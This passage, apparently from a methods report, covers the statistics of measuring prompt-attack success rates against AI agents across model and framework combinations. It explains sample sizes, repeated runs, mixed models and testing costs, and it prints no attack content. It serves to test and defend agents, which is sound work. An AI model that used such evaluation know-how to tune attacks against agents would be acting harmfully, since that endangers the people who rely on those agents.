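An interaction between model and framework is harder to measure than a simple difference because it combines the errors of four rates instead of two. With $n$ scenarios and attack success rates near 50%, the 95% margins are approximately

$$\text{difference: } 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{interaction: } \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n}}$$

| Scenarios per combination | Margin for a difference between two combinations | Margin for the interaction |
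|---|---|---|
| 47 | ±20 points | ±29 points |
| 150 | ±11 points | ±16 points |
| 300 | ±8 points | ±11 points |
| 600 | ±6 points | ±8 points |

These margins assume one run per scenario and independent results. Running the same scenarios on all four combinations usually makes the real margins smaller, because scenario difficulty then affects them all. But a 47-scenario test is still likely to miss an interaction like the 17-point one between GLM-5.1 and MiniMax.

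Repeating each scenario helps less than adding new ones. If a tester runs $n$ scenarios $R$ times each, the results are worth about as much as single runs of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nR}{1+(R-1)\rho}$$

different scenarios. Here $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. It is 1 if the repeats always agree and 0 if they tell the tester as much as new scenarios would. With $\rho = 0.7$, running 47 scenarios five times gives 235 results but only as much precision as 62 different scenarios. Someone who can afford 300 runs per combination would do better with 100 scenarios run three times (worth 125) than with 60 run five times (worth 79).

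Repeated runs are still necessary because a single run can't distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails unpredictably. Researchers at Princeton University use five runs per task to make this distinction. Suppose attacks on two agents both succeed 20% of the time. The first agent always fails in the same 20 scenarios out of 100, while the second has a 20% chance of failing in each scenario on every attempt. After five attempts per scenario, the first agent has still failed in only 20% of scenarios, but the second has failed at least once in about 67% ($1 - 0.8^5$). The first agent's owner also has a definite list of weaknesses to fix.

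A more complete analysis can use the results of every run at once. In the model

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \mu + \alpha_M + \beta_F + \gamma_{MF} + u_i$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the attack in scenario $i$ succeeds, and $u_i$ describes how easy that scenario is for the attacker. The other terms are a baseline and the effects of the language model, the framework and their interaction. This is a generalized linear mixed model. NIST applied such models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that in many cases they estimated uncertainty more precisely than current methods. The benchmarks tested ability, not security, but repeated attacks on a shared set of scenarios produce data with a similar structure.

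#### Can small teams afford this?

Filling in the form takes little work, since most entries already exist in the test scripts. The experiment takes more, but still not much for short scenarios. Shan and colleagues report that their models typically took two to five seconds per turn. At that speed, 47 scenarios of up to three turns take at most 5 to 12 minutes. Five runs on each of four combinations would take about an hour and a half to four hours, plus the time needed to set up a second framework and check the results.

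The work required is a much stronger objection when tests use long conversations, human attackers or adaptive attacks. The 120 cases from Wei and colleagues have 64 turns each. Running them one after another, three times on each of four combinations, would take 51 to 128 hours at the same speed. Long conversations also take more compute because the model has to process a growing history. Human red-teamers would need to attack four systems instead of one, and an attack tuned separately for each combination would have to be tuned four times.

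The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science acknowledges that outside evaluators often have few resources, and leaves open whether versions of evaluations that need fewer resources count as good practice. For agent security, a smaller test is fine if its claims are limited to what was tested. A team that has the resources to test only one combination of model and configuration should still publish its result and say that it applies to that combination.
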